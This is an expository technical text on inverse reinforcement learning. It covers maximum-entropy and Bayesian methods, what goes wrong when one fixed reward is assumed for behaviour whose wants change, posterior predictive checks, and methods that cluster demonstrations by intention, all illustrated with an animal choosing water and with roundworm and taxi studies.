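The gradient is still observed minus expected feature counts. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also derives a compact form of the log-likelihood for large data sets. Up to a constant, it is the average reward of the demonstrations under θ minus the value V_0 of the starting state, so the data again enter only as an average. If γ is below 1, the average gives later choices less weight, so the result oddly depends on the order of the choices, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. With γ = 0.99, a single recording of the animal gives x = +0.74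 if the thirsty half comes first and −0.74 if the sated half does.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also prove that their distribution minimises the worst-case log-loss for someone predicting the behaviour from only the environment's dynamics and the average feature counts. For the balanced data, someone who knows only that half the choices went to the water cannot guarantee a loss below 1 bit per choice. Someone with the full recording can do much better, because the order of the choices shows when the animal was thirsty.

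Their helicopter experiment tested the method on noisy demonstrations of one fixed goal. They added noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller and recorded five 100-step flights in a simulator. Maximum-margin planning learned a cost function that led to poor control, because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The controller from the maximum-causal-entropy fit did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true costs. Treating inconsistency as noise was correct here because the researchers had added the noise themselves, but doing the same with the animal misclassifies half of its purposeful behaviour as errors.

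### A fixed reward with a changing policy

Because the policy π_t can vary with time, a fixed reward can produce behaviour that changes as a deadline approaches, as with the football team a goal down with two minutes left.

For example, suppose that the animal is at home and stays thirsty throughout. To reach the water it must climb a ridge, which takes one step and costs 4. After that it drinks at every remaining step, and each drink is worth 2. Staying home earns 0 and leaves the climb available at the next step. With no discounting, the soft recursion gives these probabilities of climbing:

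| Steps left after this one | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of climbing | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

With two steps left, climbing gives the animal no net gain, and with fewer it leaves the animal worse off. An observer who ignored the deadline would see the animal's probability of heading for the water fall from 0.86 to 0.12. These values are close to the probabilities for the thirsty and sated animals in the original example, although the reward never changed here.

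The deadline can explain the change only if the animal knows about it. Models with an infinite horizon can't use this explanation, because the time remaining never changes and the policy is therefore stationary. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) shows this for a single parameterised reward. Under that assumption, a lasting change of behaviour in the same state is evidence that the fixed-reward model is wrong somewhere. The choice of horizon therefore affects whether a change in behaviour counts as evidence about the reward.

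Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that checks whether a fixed reward can explain a policy that varies over time. It works backwards from the end to find the longest final interval that a single reward can explain, then starts a new interval and repeats the search. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of reward switches in polynomial time. For the animal at the ridge, it would find none. In the original example, the future terms cancel, so the difference in reward has to equal the log-odds of the choice. The log-odds are +2 in one half of the recording and −2 in the other, so the algorithm would find one switch. However, it needs the action probabilities at every step, and one recording contains only one choice per step. An observer would need many recordings that follow the same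 schedule, or further assumptions that justify pooling data from nearby steps.

### Networks in place of weights

Later methods replaced the weighted sum θ · φ(s, a) with a neural network r_θ(s, a), whose parameters are now θ. The gradient has the same form, except that the derivatives of the network's output replace the feature counts. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the original justification, matching feature counts while maximizing entropy, no longer applies to a nonlinear reward, though the method still seems to work well. Maximum Entropy Deep IRL, one of the first such extensions, learned rewards from images of gridworlds.

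The expected counts still took a lot of computation, because they require solving the planning problem again after every change to θ. Guided Cost Learning estimates them from sampled trajectories, giving more weight to those that its sampling policy produces too rarely. After each update, a few steps of reinforcement learning adapt the sampling policy to the current reward. Guided Cost Learning and the method that followed it scaled to simulated robots with continuous movements.

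That method, Adversarial IRL, trains two components against each other. A policy π produces behaviour, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the demonstrations rather than from π:

D(s, a) = exp(f_θ(s, a)) / [ exp(f_θ(s, a)) + π(a | s) ]

The function f_θ is the learned reward. Training rewards the policy for making its behaviour hard to distinguish from the demonstrations. If the process converges, the discriminator D is ½ everywhere and f_θ(s, a) equals the log-probability of the demonstrator's action.

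For the animal in the 70:30 variant, that makes f_θ equal to ln 0.7 for water and ln 0.3 for home, a difference of ln(7/3), or 0.85 again. A larger network would give the same answer, because its inputs do not distinguish a thirsty choice from a sated one. Guided Cost Learning and Adversarial IRL also assume a stationary policy, justified by treating the horizon as infinite. This assumption rules out the deadline as an explanation of changing behaviour, while the reward remains fixed.

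The end of a recording also causes a practical problem, because many implementations implicitly set the reward after it to zero. If the network's design also forces the reward before the end to be positive, an agent trained on that reward will try to keep going regardless of what the demonstrations contained. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Hopper, a simulated robot that has to hop without falling. A constant positive reward until the robot falls is enough to produce seemingly competent hopping, even though it contains no information about the demonstrations. Good performance in such a test is therefore weak evidence that the method recovered the demonstrator's reward.

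The maximum-entropy choice model is still standard. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust described the closely related soft Q-learning framework as now prevalent in IRL. They also reported that the Google Maps project improved global route quality by 16 to 24%, so pooling preferences on a huge scale can work well in practice. Shehab and colleagues observed in 2025 that most IRL methods still assumed a static reward. Their work keeps the soft Bellman recursion but replaces r with a time-varying r_t. Researchers who study mice use static maximum-entropy models as the baseline that models with a changing reward must outperform.

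## Bayesian methods: a distribution over one reward

The methods so far return a single estimate of the reward and don't show how many other rewards fit the data almost as well. Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over reward functions. In the model that Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, one reward function produces all of the behaviour, and the distribution describes only the observer's uncertainty about which one it is. Even when the distribution has two peaks, the model assumes that the animal has one set of wants.

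### A single draw from the prior

The model starts with a prior P(R), the probability the observer gives each reward function before seeing any behaviour, in which the agent's reward function is a single draw. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing about the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably have negligible rewards. For tasks with a few valuable goal states, they suggest a Beta prior with peaks at the high and low ends.

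The second ingredient is the likelihood, the probability of the observed choices under a given R. For n recorded pairs of states and actions, it is

P(D | R) = Π_i exp(αQ*(s_i, a_i; R)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s_i, b; R))

where D is the data and each factor is the Boltzmann policy's probability for one choice. (Ramachandran and Amir fold the denominator into a constant. It varies with R, however, so later papers write it out.) Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the observer's distribution after seeing the data:

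P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R)

Ramachandran and Amir justify the product by writing, "Because the expert's policy is stationary, we can make the following independence assumption". A stationary policy does not depend on earlier events, so once the observer knows R, earlier choices do not help predict the next one.

This step requires every choice to share the same R. Suppose the imaginary animal is thirsty half the time, and an observer who doesn't know whether it is thirsty watches two successive choices made in the same condition. Each choice is water with probability 0.5, as x = 0 predicts. The probability that both are water is ½(0.88² + 0.12²), or about 0.395, rather than the 0.25 it would be if the choices were independent, because a first visit to the water suggests thirst and raises the probability of a second to 0.79. The choices are independent given the animal's reward at each moment,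 but the formula has only one R for all of them.

Ramachandran and Amir list the use of evidence from multiple experts as one advantage of their approach, but this likelihood requires all the experts to share a reward. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) still make this assumption in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which uses the same product over all recorded choices. They improve the computation by training a neural network to represent a distribution over Q* values, then rearranging the Bellman equation to obtain the rewards. They describe their method as the first in Bayesian IRL to demonstrate learning from raw pixels.

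The Bayesian framework also covers several older methods. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a Laplace prior and a fully known optimal policy, the single most probable reward, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, is the one that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns. Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that maximum-entropy IRL and maximum-margin planning without its loss term also return MAP estimates, each with a suitable prior and likelihood.

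### Sampling rewards, and what their mean is for

The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves around a grid of possible reward vectors:

1. Pick a starting reward vector R and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring vector R′ at random and compute the value of every action under the current policy.
3. If some action now beats the policy's own choice, update the policy, which usually takes only a few steps of computation because R′ is so close to R.
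4. Move to R′ if it is more probable than R. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In the long run the walk visits each vector in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited vectors approximates the posterior mean. Each visited vector is one complete reward function, which the algorithm scores against the entire data set.

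The posterior mean is the estimate of the reward that minimises expected squared error. An apprentice can also use it to choose a policy. A fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The optimal policy for the mean reward is therefore the best choice for an apprentice who must commit to one policy without knowing which reward is true.

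Ramachandran and Amir tested their method against Ng and Russell's on random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states. One simulated agent learned by trial and error and stopped before its policy was optimal, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true reward and produced better policies.

Choi and Kim later compared the posterior mean with the MAP estimate and several older methods. In one test, each method received ten 50-step demonstrations on a 24 by 24 grid with 36 reward weights. Choi and Kim had drawn the true weights from the Gaussian prior. Lower figures are better in both columns.

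| Method | Distance from true weights | Value lost by the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 3.27 | 1.38 |
| Posterior mean, Gaussian prior | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| MAP, uniform prior | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| MAP, Gaussian prior | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Maximum entropy | 6.05 | 0.33 |
| Maximum-margin planning | 0.85 | 10.74 |

With a uniform prior, the MAP estimate was farther from the true weights than the posterior mean, yet its policy lost less than a tenth as much value as the mean's. Choi and Kim attribute this to the averaging, because the mean includes infinitely many rewards that conflict with the demonstrations. They construct a chain of five states in which the optimal policy for the posterior mean takes the wrong action in the first state, even though the prior is centred on the true reward. The demonstrator had just one reward in all of these tests, so the posterior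 mean can lead to a poor policy even in that case.

### Uncertainty about a reward, and variation in it

Suppose the observer considers only two possibilities, x = +2 and x = −2, and gives each a prior probability of one half. A visit to the water is e², or about 7.4, times as likely under the first as under the second, and a visit home is less likely by the same factor. The balanced data contain 100 visits to each place, so the factors cancel and the posterior is again 50:50.

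This posterior gives equal probability to two false claims, that the animal was thirsty throughout and that it was sated throughout. It does not describe an animal that is thirsty half the time, although it can look as if it does. One more visit to the water would raise the probability of "thirsty throughout" to 88%. For the 70:30 data, the odds in favour of "thirsty throughout" exceed 10⁶⁹ to 1, although the animal was sated for 47 of the 200 choices.

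If the animal is thirsty for the first 100 choices, the odds reach about 10⁶⁶ to 1 in favour of permanent thirst, and the next 100 choices then bring them back to even. The observer never gives any probability to a change, because neither hypothesis includes one.

*Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) draws the same distinction for statistical models in general. Averaging hypotheses by posterior probability assumes that exactly one of them produced all the data. Minka's example has three overlapping circles, each a hypothesis about which points belong to a class. The true class contains the points inside at least two circles, so a majority vote classifies every point correctly. As data accumulate, the Bayesian average puts more weight on the one circle that fits slightly better and becomes less accurate.

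Minka's remedy is to apply Bayes' theorem to a richer set of hypotheses that includes combinations of the original ones. The equivalent in IRL is a prior over hypotheses that combine several rewards with a rule for when each applies. Bayesian inference can accommodate a changing reward as long as at least one hypothesis includes a change.

### More data, more confidence in the wrong value

Considering a wider range of candidates prevents the wild swings, but the error remains. Suppose x can be any number and has a weak prior, such as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10. With this much data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution centered on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n p(1 − p)), where p is the share of choices for water.

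| Data | Choices | Centre | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 200 | 0 | 0.14 | −0.28 to 0.28 |
| Balanced | 2,000 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.09 to 0.09 |
| 70:30 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.54 to 1.15 |
| 70:30 | 2,000 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.75 to 0.94 |

In the first row, both true values are 14 standard deviations from the centre. With 200 choices, the interval for the 70:30 data at least includes the animal's average reward of about 1.06, but with 2,000 choices it excludes even that average.

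A general theorem predicts this behaviour. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a model's probabilities q are from the true probabilities p:

D(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

The divergence is the average extra log-loss from predicting with q when the data follow p. After n choices, the log of the likelihood ratio between two values x₁ and x₂ is approximately n times the difference between their divergences. Even if that difference is small, the product grows without limit as n increases, while the prior's contribution stays fixed. After 200 choices in the 70:30 data, the likelihood of x = 0.85 is about 12 billion times that of x = +2, the animal's true reward when thirsty.

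When no parameter value matches the process that produced the data, the posterior shrinks, under certain conditions, to the value with the smallest divergence from the truth and becomes approximately normal around it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) prove this in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, a more detailed version of the result Berk published in 1966 in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. The theorem does not guarantee that the best value is a good one.

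Berk also showed that when several values are equally close to the truth, the posterior need not converge. This can happen with the two candidates +2 and −2. If the animal's thirst comes and goes at random and is present half the time, the difference between the two counts is a random walk, and the posterior keeps moving between near-certainty in +2 and near-certainty in −2.

The posterior's width is also unreliable. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that under misspecification a 95% interval can contain the best-fitting value far more or far less often than 95% of the time. If the animal is thirsty for exactly half of each recording, the estimate of x varies between recordings with a standard deviation of 0.09, while the posterior's standard deviation is 0.14. If the animal is either thirsty or sated for the whole of each recording, the estimate jumps between +2 and −2, while each posterior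 has a standard deviation of about 0.22.

This matters most when a system uses the posterior to decide what to do next. Bajgar and colleagues use posterior uncertainty to choose the most informative starting state for the next demonstration. If the demonstrations were the animal's choices, uncertainty about x would fall steadily and further demonstrations would appear to add little, even though the system had not found either of the true rewards.

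### Repairs that blame the agent

An observer who keeps a single reward can still improve the model's fit by assuming that the agent is less reliable, which means lowering α. The choices alone cannot separate α from x, but suppose the observer knows from other work that water is worth +2 to a thirsty animal. With x fixed at +2, the 70:30 data give α = 0.42. Under this model, the animal always wanted water but failed to choose it 60 times out of 200. In most of those 60 cases, the animal was actually sated and chose what it wanted.

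The model can also assume that the animal sometimes lapses, ignoring its reward and picking at random. If the animal otherwise follows x = +2 with α = 1, it must lapse on 47% of choices to match the 70:30 data. Both repairs match the balanced data only if behaviour is completely random, with α = 0 or a lapse on every choice.

These accounts make different predictions when the environment changes. In the earlier example, a hill reduced the reward for going to the water by 1.

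| Share of choices for water after the hill appears | Balanced | 70:30 |
|---|---|---|
| True animal | 39% | 57% |
| One reward, α = 1 | 27% | 46% |
| x = +2, lower α | 50% | 60% |

The lower α does well on the 70:30 data because the animal's reward is +2 most of the time. On the balanced data, it predicts that the hill will make no difference, because an animal that chooses at random would not respond to the hill.

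Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied the general problem by simulating agents with known biases, such as short-sightedness or excessive optimism, and inferring their rewards. Treating a systematic bias as random noise sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. None of their agents had a changing reward, but the same would happen with the animal, because a broad prior gives both +2 and −2 a reasonable probability and the posterior from the balanced data gives them almost none. Chan and colleagues also found that a model with the right type of bias did better than the noise model even when its parameters were somewhat wrong. A rough model of a changing reward might likewise do better than a noisy model of a fixed one.

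Setting α too low also causes problems when the reward is fixed. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer rewards that depend on past events. They warn that too low a value can make hypotheses that fit the data less well look more plausible than the true one. If α is too high, the likelihoods of neighbouring hypotheses differ so much that the search algorithm gets stuck.

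Rawat and Rust explain that economists interpret the noise more charitably, as the part of the agent's state that the observer cannot see. Thirst fits that description well. But the shocks in the standard model are momentary, whereas the animal's thirst may last for a hundred choices, so this interpretation still doesn't justify multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices.

### Comparing the data with the model's own simulations

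A posterior predictive check can reveal the fault. The observer draws a value of x from the posterior, simulates 200 choices with it, and repeats this many times. If the real recording looks unusual among the simulated ones, the model is missing something.

The observer has to decide which feature of the recording to compare. *Posterior predictive checking*, a section of an online statistics book, gives the example of a basketball player who makes a long streak of shots and then misses a long streak. A success rate of 0.5 fits the total number of hits, but independent shots would switch between hits and misses far more often than the player's did, which switched only once.

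The same comparison works for the animal. The table gives approximate results for three recordings, each with 100 thirsty and 100 sated choices. In the first recording, thirst ends halfway through. In the second, it comes and goes in blocks of 25 choices, and in the third, it varies at random between choices. The fitted model is the same for all three, and its column shows the mean and standard deviation of simulations from it.

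| Feature | Fitted model | Ends halfway | Blocks of 25 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to water | 100 ± 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Visits to water, first half minus second half | 0 ± 7 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches between water and home | 99 ± 7 | 42 | 46 | 100 |

The total number of visits can't show that x = 0 is wrong, because the observer fitted x to that number. Comparing the two halves works for the first recording, where they differ by more than ten standard deviations, but not for the second, where both halves contain the same amount of thirst. Counting switches works for both. No feature of the choices can reveal the error in the third recording, because randomly varying thirst produces sequences with exactly the same probabilities as a series of coin tosses. The observer could discover that error only through a change in the environment, such as the hill, or a measurement of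 thirst itself.

A failed posterior predictive check rules out a model with one fixed reward and independent choices, but it does not identify the cause of the failure. For example, an animal that is still learning where the water is will behave differently in the two halves of a recording even if its thirst never changes. *Posterior predictive checking* (Vehtari and Gelman, 2024) applies such checks to data on how dogs learn, which Bush and Mosteller published in 1955.

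An observer who suspects that the reward changed can fit each half of a recording separately. This gives about +2 and −2 for the first recording, each with a standard deviation of 0.31. It gives 0 for both halves of the second recording, because each half contains two thirsty blocks and two sated ones.

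## A separate reward for each group of demonstrations

An experimenter who controls an animal's condition knows where to cut a recording. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) had this advantage in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, a study of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long.

### Fed worms and starved worms

Yamaguchi and colleagues kept worms at 20°C, some with food and some without. They placed 80 to 150 worms at a time in the middle of an agar plate that was warmer at one end than the other, and tracked individual worms for 60 minutes. The plates ran from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C. Fed worms gathered near 20°C on all three, while starved worms avoided that temperature.

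A worm can't tell where it is on the plate, so the researchers defined its state as the current temperature T and the rate dT at which that temperature is changing. Their model has no list of actions. Instead, the worm has a default motion p(s′ | s), roughly "keep going the same way", and pays a cost for steering away from it. The best policy is then

π(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) exp(v(s′)) / Σ_y p(y | s) exp(v(y))

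where v(s) is the value of a state, the future reward minus the future cost of steering. The researchers chose the v that made the recorded movements most probable, with a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring states. The reward follows from r(s) = v(s) − log Σ_s′ p(s′ | s) exp(v(s′)). They did all this separately for fed and starved worms.

For fed worms, the most desirable state was a steady 20°C. They favoured warming below that temperature and cooling above it, a strategy the researchers call directed migration. They also tended to move along lines of constant temperature. In cross-validation, a model with both T and dT predicted their movements better than one with T alone (p = 0.0002). Starved worms still followed lines of constant temperature, but they did not show directed migration, and they found 20°C less desirable than the temperatures around it. If one reward had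 been fitted to both groups, the fed worms' peak at 20°C and the starved worms' dip there would have tended to offset each other.

Starved worms might behave this way because they sense temperature less well, not because they want something else. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that worms without AFD neurons, which sense changes in temperature, also lost directed migration. But a later study, *Feeding state functionally reconfigures a sensory circuit to drive thermosensory behavioral plasticity*, found that starvation disrupted worms' movement towards cooler places without affecting how AFD neurons responded to temperature. This suggests that starvation changes how the worm uses the signal, although the two experiments starved and tested their worms differently.

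Within each group, the reward is still fixed for the whole hour, even though a fed worm presumably grew hungrier during the recording because the plates had no food.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

Often the observer knows only that the demonstrations may reflect different wants. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, assume that there are K intentions, each with its own reward parameters θ_k, and that every demonstration has one hidden label saying which intention produced it. If ρ_k is the share of demonstrations with intention k, the likelihood of the data is

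P(D | ρ, θ) = Π_i Σ_k ρ_k Π_t π_k(a_t⁽ⁱ⁾ | s_t⁽ⁱ⁾)

where π_k is the Boltzmann policy for θ_k, and s_t⁽ⁱ⁾ and a_t⁽ⁱ⁾ are the state and action at step t of demonstration i. With K = 1 this is the single-reward likelihood again. The sum over k comes before the product over t, so a demonstration keeps the same reward from its first step to its last.

If the labels were known, the observer could fit each reward separately, and if the rewards were known, the labels would be easy to guess. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between the two:

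1. Start with random values for the shares ρ_k and the reward parameters θ_k.
2. In the E step, calculate the responsibility of each cluster for each demonstration, which is the probability that the demonstration belongs to that cluster under the current values: z_ik = ρ_k Π_t π_k(a_t⁽ⁱ⁾ | s_t⁽ⁱ⁾) / Σ_j ρ_j Π_t π_j(a_t⁽ⁱ⁾ | s_t⁽ⁱ⁾).
3. In the M step, set each share to the average responsibility, ρ_k = (1/N) Σ_i z_ik, where N is the number of demonstrations. Then refit each reward to all the demonstrations, weighted by responsibility, by choosing the θ_k that maximises Σ_i z_ik Σ_t log π_k(a_t⁽ⁱ⁾ | s_t⁽ⁱ⁾).
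4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.

Fitting a reward in the M step is an ordinary IRL problem with weighted demonstrations, which Babeş-Vroman and colleagues solve by gradient ascent. To make the likelihood smooth, they replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with an average of the action values, weighted by their Boltzmann probabilities.

Suppose the imaginary animal's 200 balanced choices come from eight recordings of 25 choices each. It goes to the water 22 times in each of the four thirsty recordings and 3 times in each of the four sated ones. EM starts with equal shares and two rewards that barely differ.

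| | Cluster 1's responsibility for each thirsty recording | x in cluster 1 | x in cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| After round 1 | 0.87 | +1.27 | −1.27 |
| After round 2 | over 0.9999 | +1.99 | −1.99 |

Two rounds are enough because the algorithm uses all 25 choices in a recording to assign its label. With only one choice per recording, no algorithm could find the groups, just as no check on the choices could reveal thirst that varied at random.

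### Puddles and motorways

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with puddles between the start and the goal. Five paths came from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. Someone who ignores puddles can still miss them by luck, so some paths were ambiguous. The researchers deliberately set K to 5, more than they needed. EM assigned the clear cases to the right expert and divided the ambiguous ones between clusters. For example, after the first round it gave one path from the second expert a 0.3 probability of belonging to the first. The five clusters contained only two distinct policies.

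They also used a version of Abbeel and Ng's motorway simulator, this time without telling the algorithm which style each recording came from. A person imitated four kinds of driver, who differed in whether they hit other cars and whether they minded leaving the road. EM sorted the recordings into six clusters. The researchers then gave the system a new recording of one style, a learner who avoided collisions but didn't mind going off the road, and scored the resulting policy by that driver's reward. Clustering did better than either pooling all the recordings or using only the new one. This is direct evidence that pooling worsens performance when demonstrators want different things, at least with four deliberately contrasting styles.

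### Good likelihood, wrong groups

An EM round never lowers the likelihood if the M step finds the best fit, but EM can stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the fit but a very different grouping would. It can also fail to separate the clusters. If both of the animal's clusters begin with the same reward, each has half the responsibility for every recording, both rewards become 0, and further rounds change nothing.

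Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, choose EM's starting point by grouping demonstrations with similar behaviour. Their method computes the discounted feature counts of each demonstration, groups similar ones with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and fits a reward to each group. EM then starts from these rewards. They also study a simpler version, which uses each group's average feature counts as its initial reward weights. They prove that this starting point is close to one at which EM would settle, provided that the intentions produce mostly separate clusters of feature counts.

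They tested this on random gridworlds in which an agent crosses from bottom to top through lanes of different materials, such as water, dirt and grass. Each of three kinds of agent preferred a different material. The table gives averages over 100 worlds, each with 100 training demonstrations, and lower is better on every measure. "Value lost" compares the learned rewards with the true ones under the most favourable pairing.

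| Starting point | EM rounds | Negative test log-likelihood | Clustering error | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Warm start | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True labels given, no EM | | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The likelihoods are too close to tell apart, yet the random start produced about four times the clustering error and nearly twice the loss of value, though the confidence intervals for value lost just overlap. A researcher with real data has only the likelihood column to go on, and could accept the wrong groups without warning.

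Snoswell and colleagues also applied the method to taxi trips in Porto, on a map of 292,604 road segments. The warm start cut training from about 198 minutes to 68 and left the likelihood essentially unchanged. In the fitted model, 85 to 90% of drivers appeared to share a preference for roads with higher speed limits, while the rest differed in the districts and kinds of road they preferred. Nobody knows the drivers' true intentions, so these groups are plausible but unconfirmed.

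### How many rewards?

Adding clusters never lowers the best achievable likelihood on the training data, so that likelihood can't be used to choose K. One remedy is the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts ½ log n from the log-likelihood for every parameter, where n is the number of observations. For the animal's eight recordings, the log-likelihood is −138.6 with one reward and −78.9 with two. The second reward adds two parameters, x and a share, which increase the penalty by about 5.3, much less than the 59.7 gain in log-likelihood. A third reward would add another 5.3 to the penalty without raising the log-likelihood. Snoswell and colleagues mention this criterion and cross-validation as options. For Porto, they ran a separate clustering model on the feature counts, which suggested about three groups.

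Bayesian methods can build the variety of rewards into the prior instead. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, give each demonstration its own reward R_i and draw all of these rewards from a common prior. In a hierarchical model of this kind, the observer is also uncertain about the population, described by parameters η:

P(η, R_1, …, R_m | D) ∝ P(η) Π_i P(R_i | η) P(D_i | R_i)

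where D_i is demonstration i. Every demonstration provides some information about η, and η in turn influences every R_i. Suppose that the population is a Gaussian centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A recording of 25 choices with 22 visits to the water gives an estimate of x = 1.99 by itself, and the common prior moves it to about 1.8. A recording of only five choices, four of them for water, gives 1.39, which moves to about 1.1. This protects short recordings from extreme estimates without forcing them to share a reward. But it doesn't sort them into groups, and this Gaussian treats 0 as the most typical reward when no recording has a reward near 0.

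Choi and Kim (2012) used a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of groups. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) describes their method as clustering trajectories, with one reward function per cluster. The 2020 paper's own example is sorting onions, where one technique sorts more onions but less accurately.

The prior works as if the demonstrations arrived one by one. Each newcomer joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the number of demonstrations already in it, or starts a new cluster with probability proportional to a constant κ. A new cluster draws its reward from a base prior P(R). Once there are data, the rule for demonstration i becomes

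P(join cluster k) ∝ n_k · P(D_i | R_k)

P(start a new cluster) ∝ κ · ∫ P(D_i | R) P(R) dR

where n_k is the number of other demonstrations in cluster k. The integral averages the likelihood over all the rewards a new cluster might have. A sampling algorithm can apply the rule to each demonstration in turn, many times over, and update the clusters' rewards as it goes.

In the animal example, suppose that κ = 1, that a new cluster is equally likely to have any probability of choosing water, and that four thirsty recordings already form one cluster with x = +2. The first sated recording fits that cluster so badly that it almost certainly starts a new one. The fourth sated recording has about a 95% chance of joining the other three and a 5% chance of starting a third cluster.

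The observer no longer chooses K, but κ still affects the number of clusters. With κ = 1, the expected number under the prior is about 2.7 for eight demonstrations and 5.9 for 200, and it keeps growing slowly with more data. The number of clusters found is therefore a poor estimate of how many different things the demonstrators want. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu, 2017) combined EM with this open-ended clustering, and had to add a resampling step to avoid generating too many unlikely clusters.

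### Sorting behaviour before fitting rewards

In all of these methods, a demonstration's final cluster depends on which reward explains it best, so a poor reward estimate can spoil the grouping, and vice versa. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) groups demonstrations by behaviour before estimating the rewards, and never revises the groups in light of those rewards. Snoswell and colleagues also grouped behaviour first, but only to give EM a starting point.

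Their method, CoMI-IRL, trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to turn each demonstration into a short vector. Training passes each demonstration through the network twice, with different random parts switched off, and adjusts the network so that the two resulting vectors are similar to each other and different from those of other demonstrations. The method then links each vector to its nearest neighbours and looks for separate or densely connected groups in the resulting graph. When the groups aren't clearly separate, it picks the settings for which small changes alter the grouping least. Finally, it runs an ordinary IRL method, such as Adversarial IRL, on each group.

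Mone and colleagues tested it on five simulated robots. They trained three or six expert policies for each robot, for behaviours such as running forwards, running backwards or balancing, and recorded 100 demonstrations of each. Their main comparison was Ess-InfoGAIL, which learns groups and rewards together and needs K and a few labelled examples. The table shows the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the groups match the true ones perfectly and about 0 when they match no better than chance. The first two methods were given the correct K.

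| Robot (number of experts) | k-means | Ess-InfoGAIL | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (6) | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Pusher (6) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Walker (3) | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Hopper (3) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah (3) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

CoMI-IRL's policies also earned significantly more than Ess-InfoGAIL's on every robot. The benefit for the learned rewards is less clear. Mone and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Walker, CoMI-IRL grouped the demonstrations much better than simple graph clustering, which had an index of 0.45. But the distances for the two methods' rewards were 0.58 and 0.59, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

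When behaviour defines the groups, demonstrations with the same goal can end up in different groups. On the Reacher, a two-jointed arm, CoMI-IRL found twelve clusters for six goals, because the arm can reach each goal with its elbow bent either way. The true reward depended only on where the fingertip was. Mone and colleagues count the extra clusters as a useful discovery, which they are for someone who wants to control the elbow. However, the rewards from the twelve clusters were 0.71 away from the true reward, farther than Ess-InfoGAIL's 0.62 with six. Taking the larger of the two rewards for each goal reduced the distance to 0.54, but an analyst would first have to know which clusters share a goal.

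The same thing could happen to the imaginary animal. If a hill lowers the value of going to the water by 3 units on some days, the thirsty animal chooses the water only 27% of the time on those days. A method that sorts by behaviour would tend to separate those days from the others, although the animal wants water just as much. Sorting by reward could keep them together, because the method's model of the environment includes the hill.

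### What splitting costs

Each extra reward leaves less data for the others. If all eight recordings had come from a thirsty animal, an estimate of x from the pooled data would have a standard deviation of 0.22. With two equal groups it would be 0.31 for each, and with eight separate fits, 0.62. In Porto, each model trained on 1,000 trips, so if 85 to 90% belong to the majority, only 100 to 150 are left to determine 24 weights for everyone else. Mone and colleagues ran into this problem when they added a new behaviour to the Walker's data. Their method split it into a large cluster and a small one, and the policy from the small cluster made the results much more variable.

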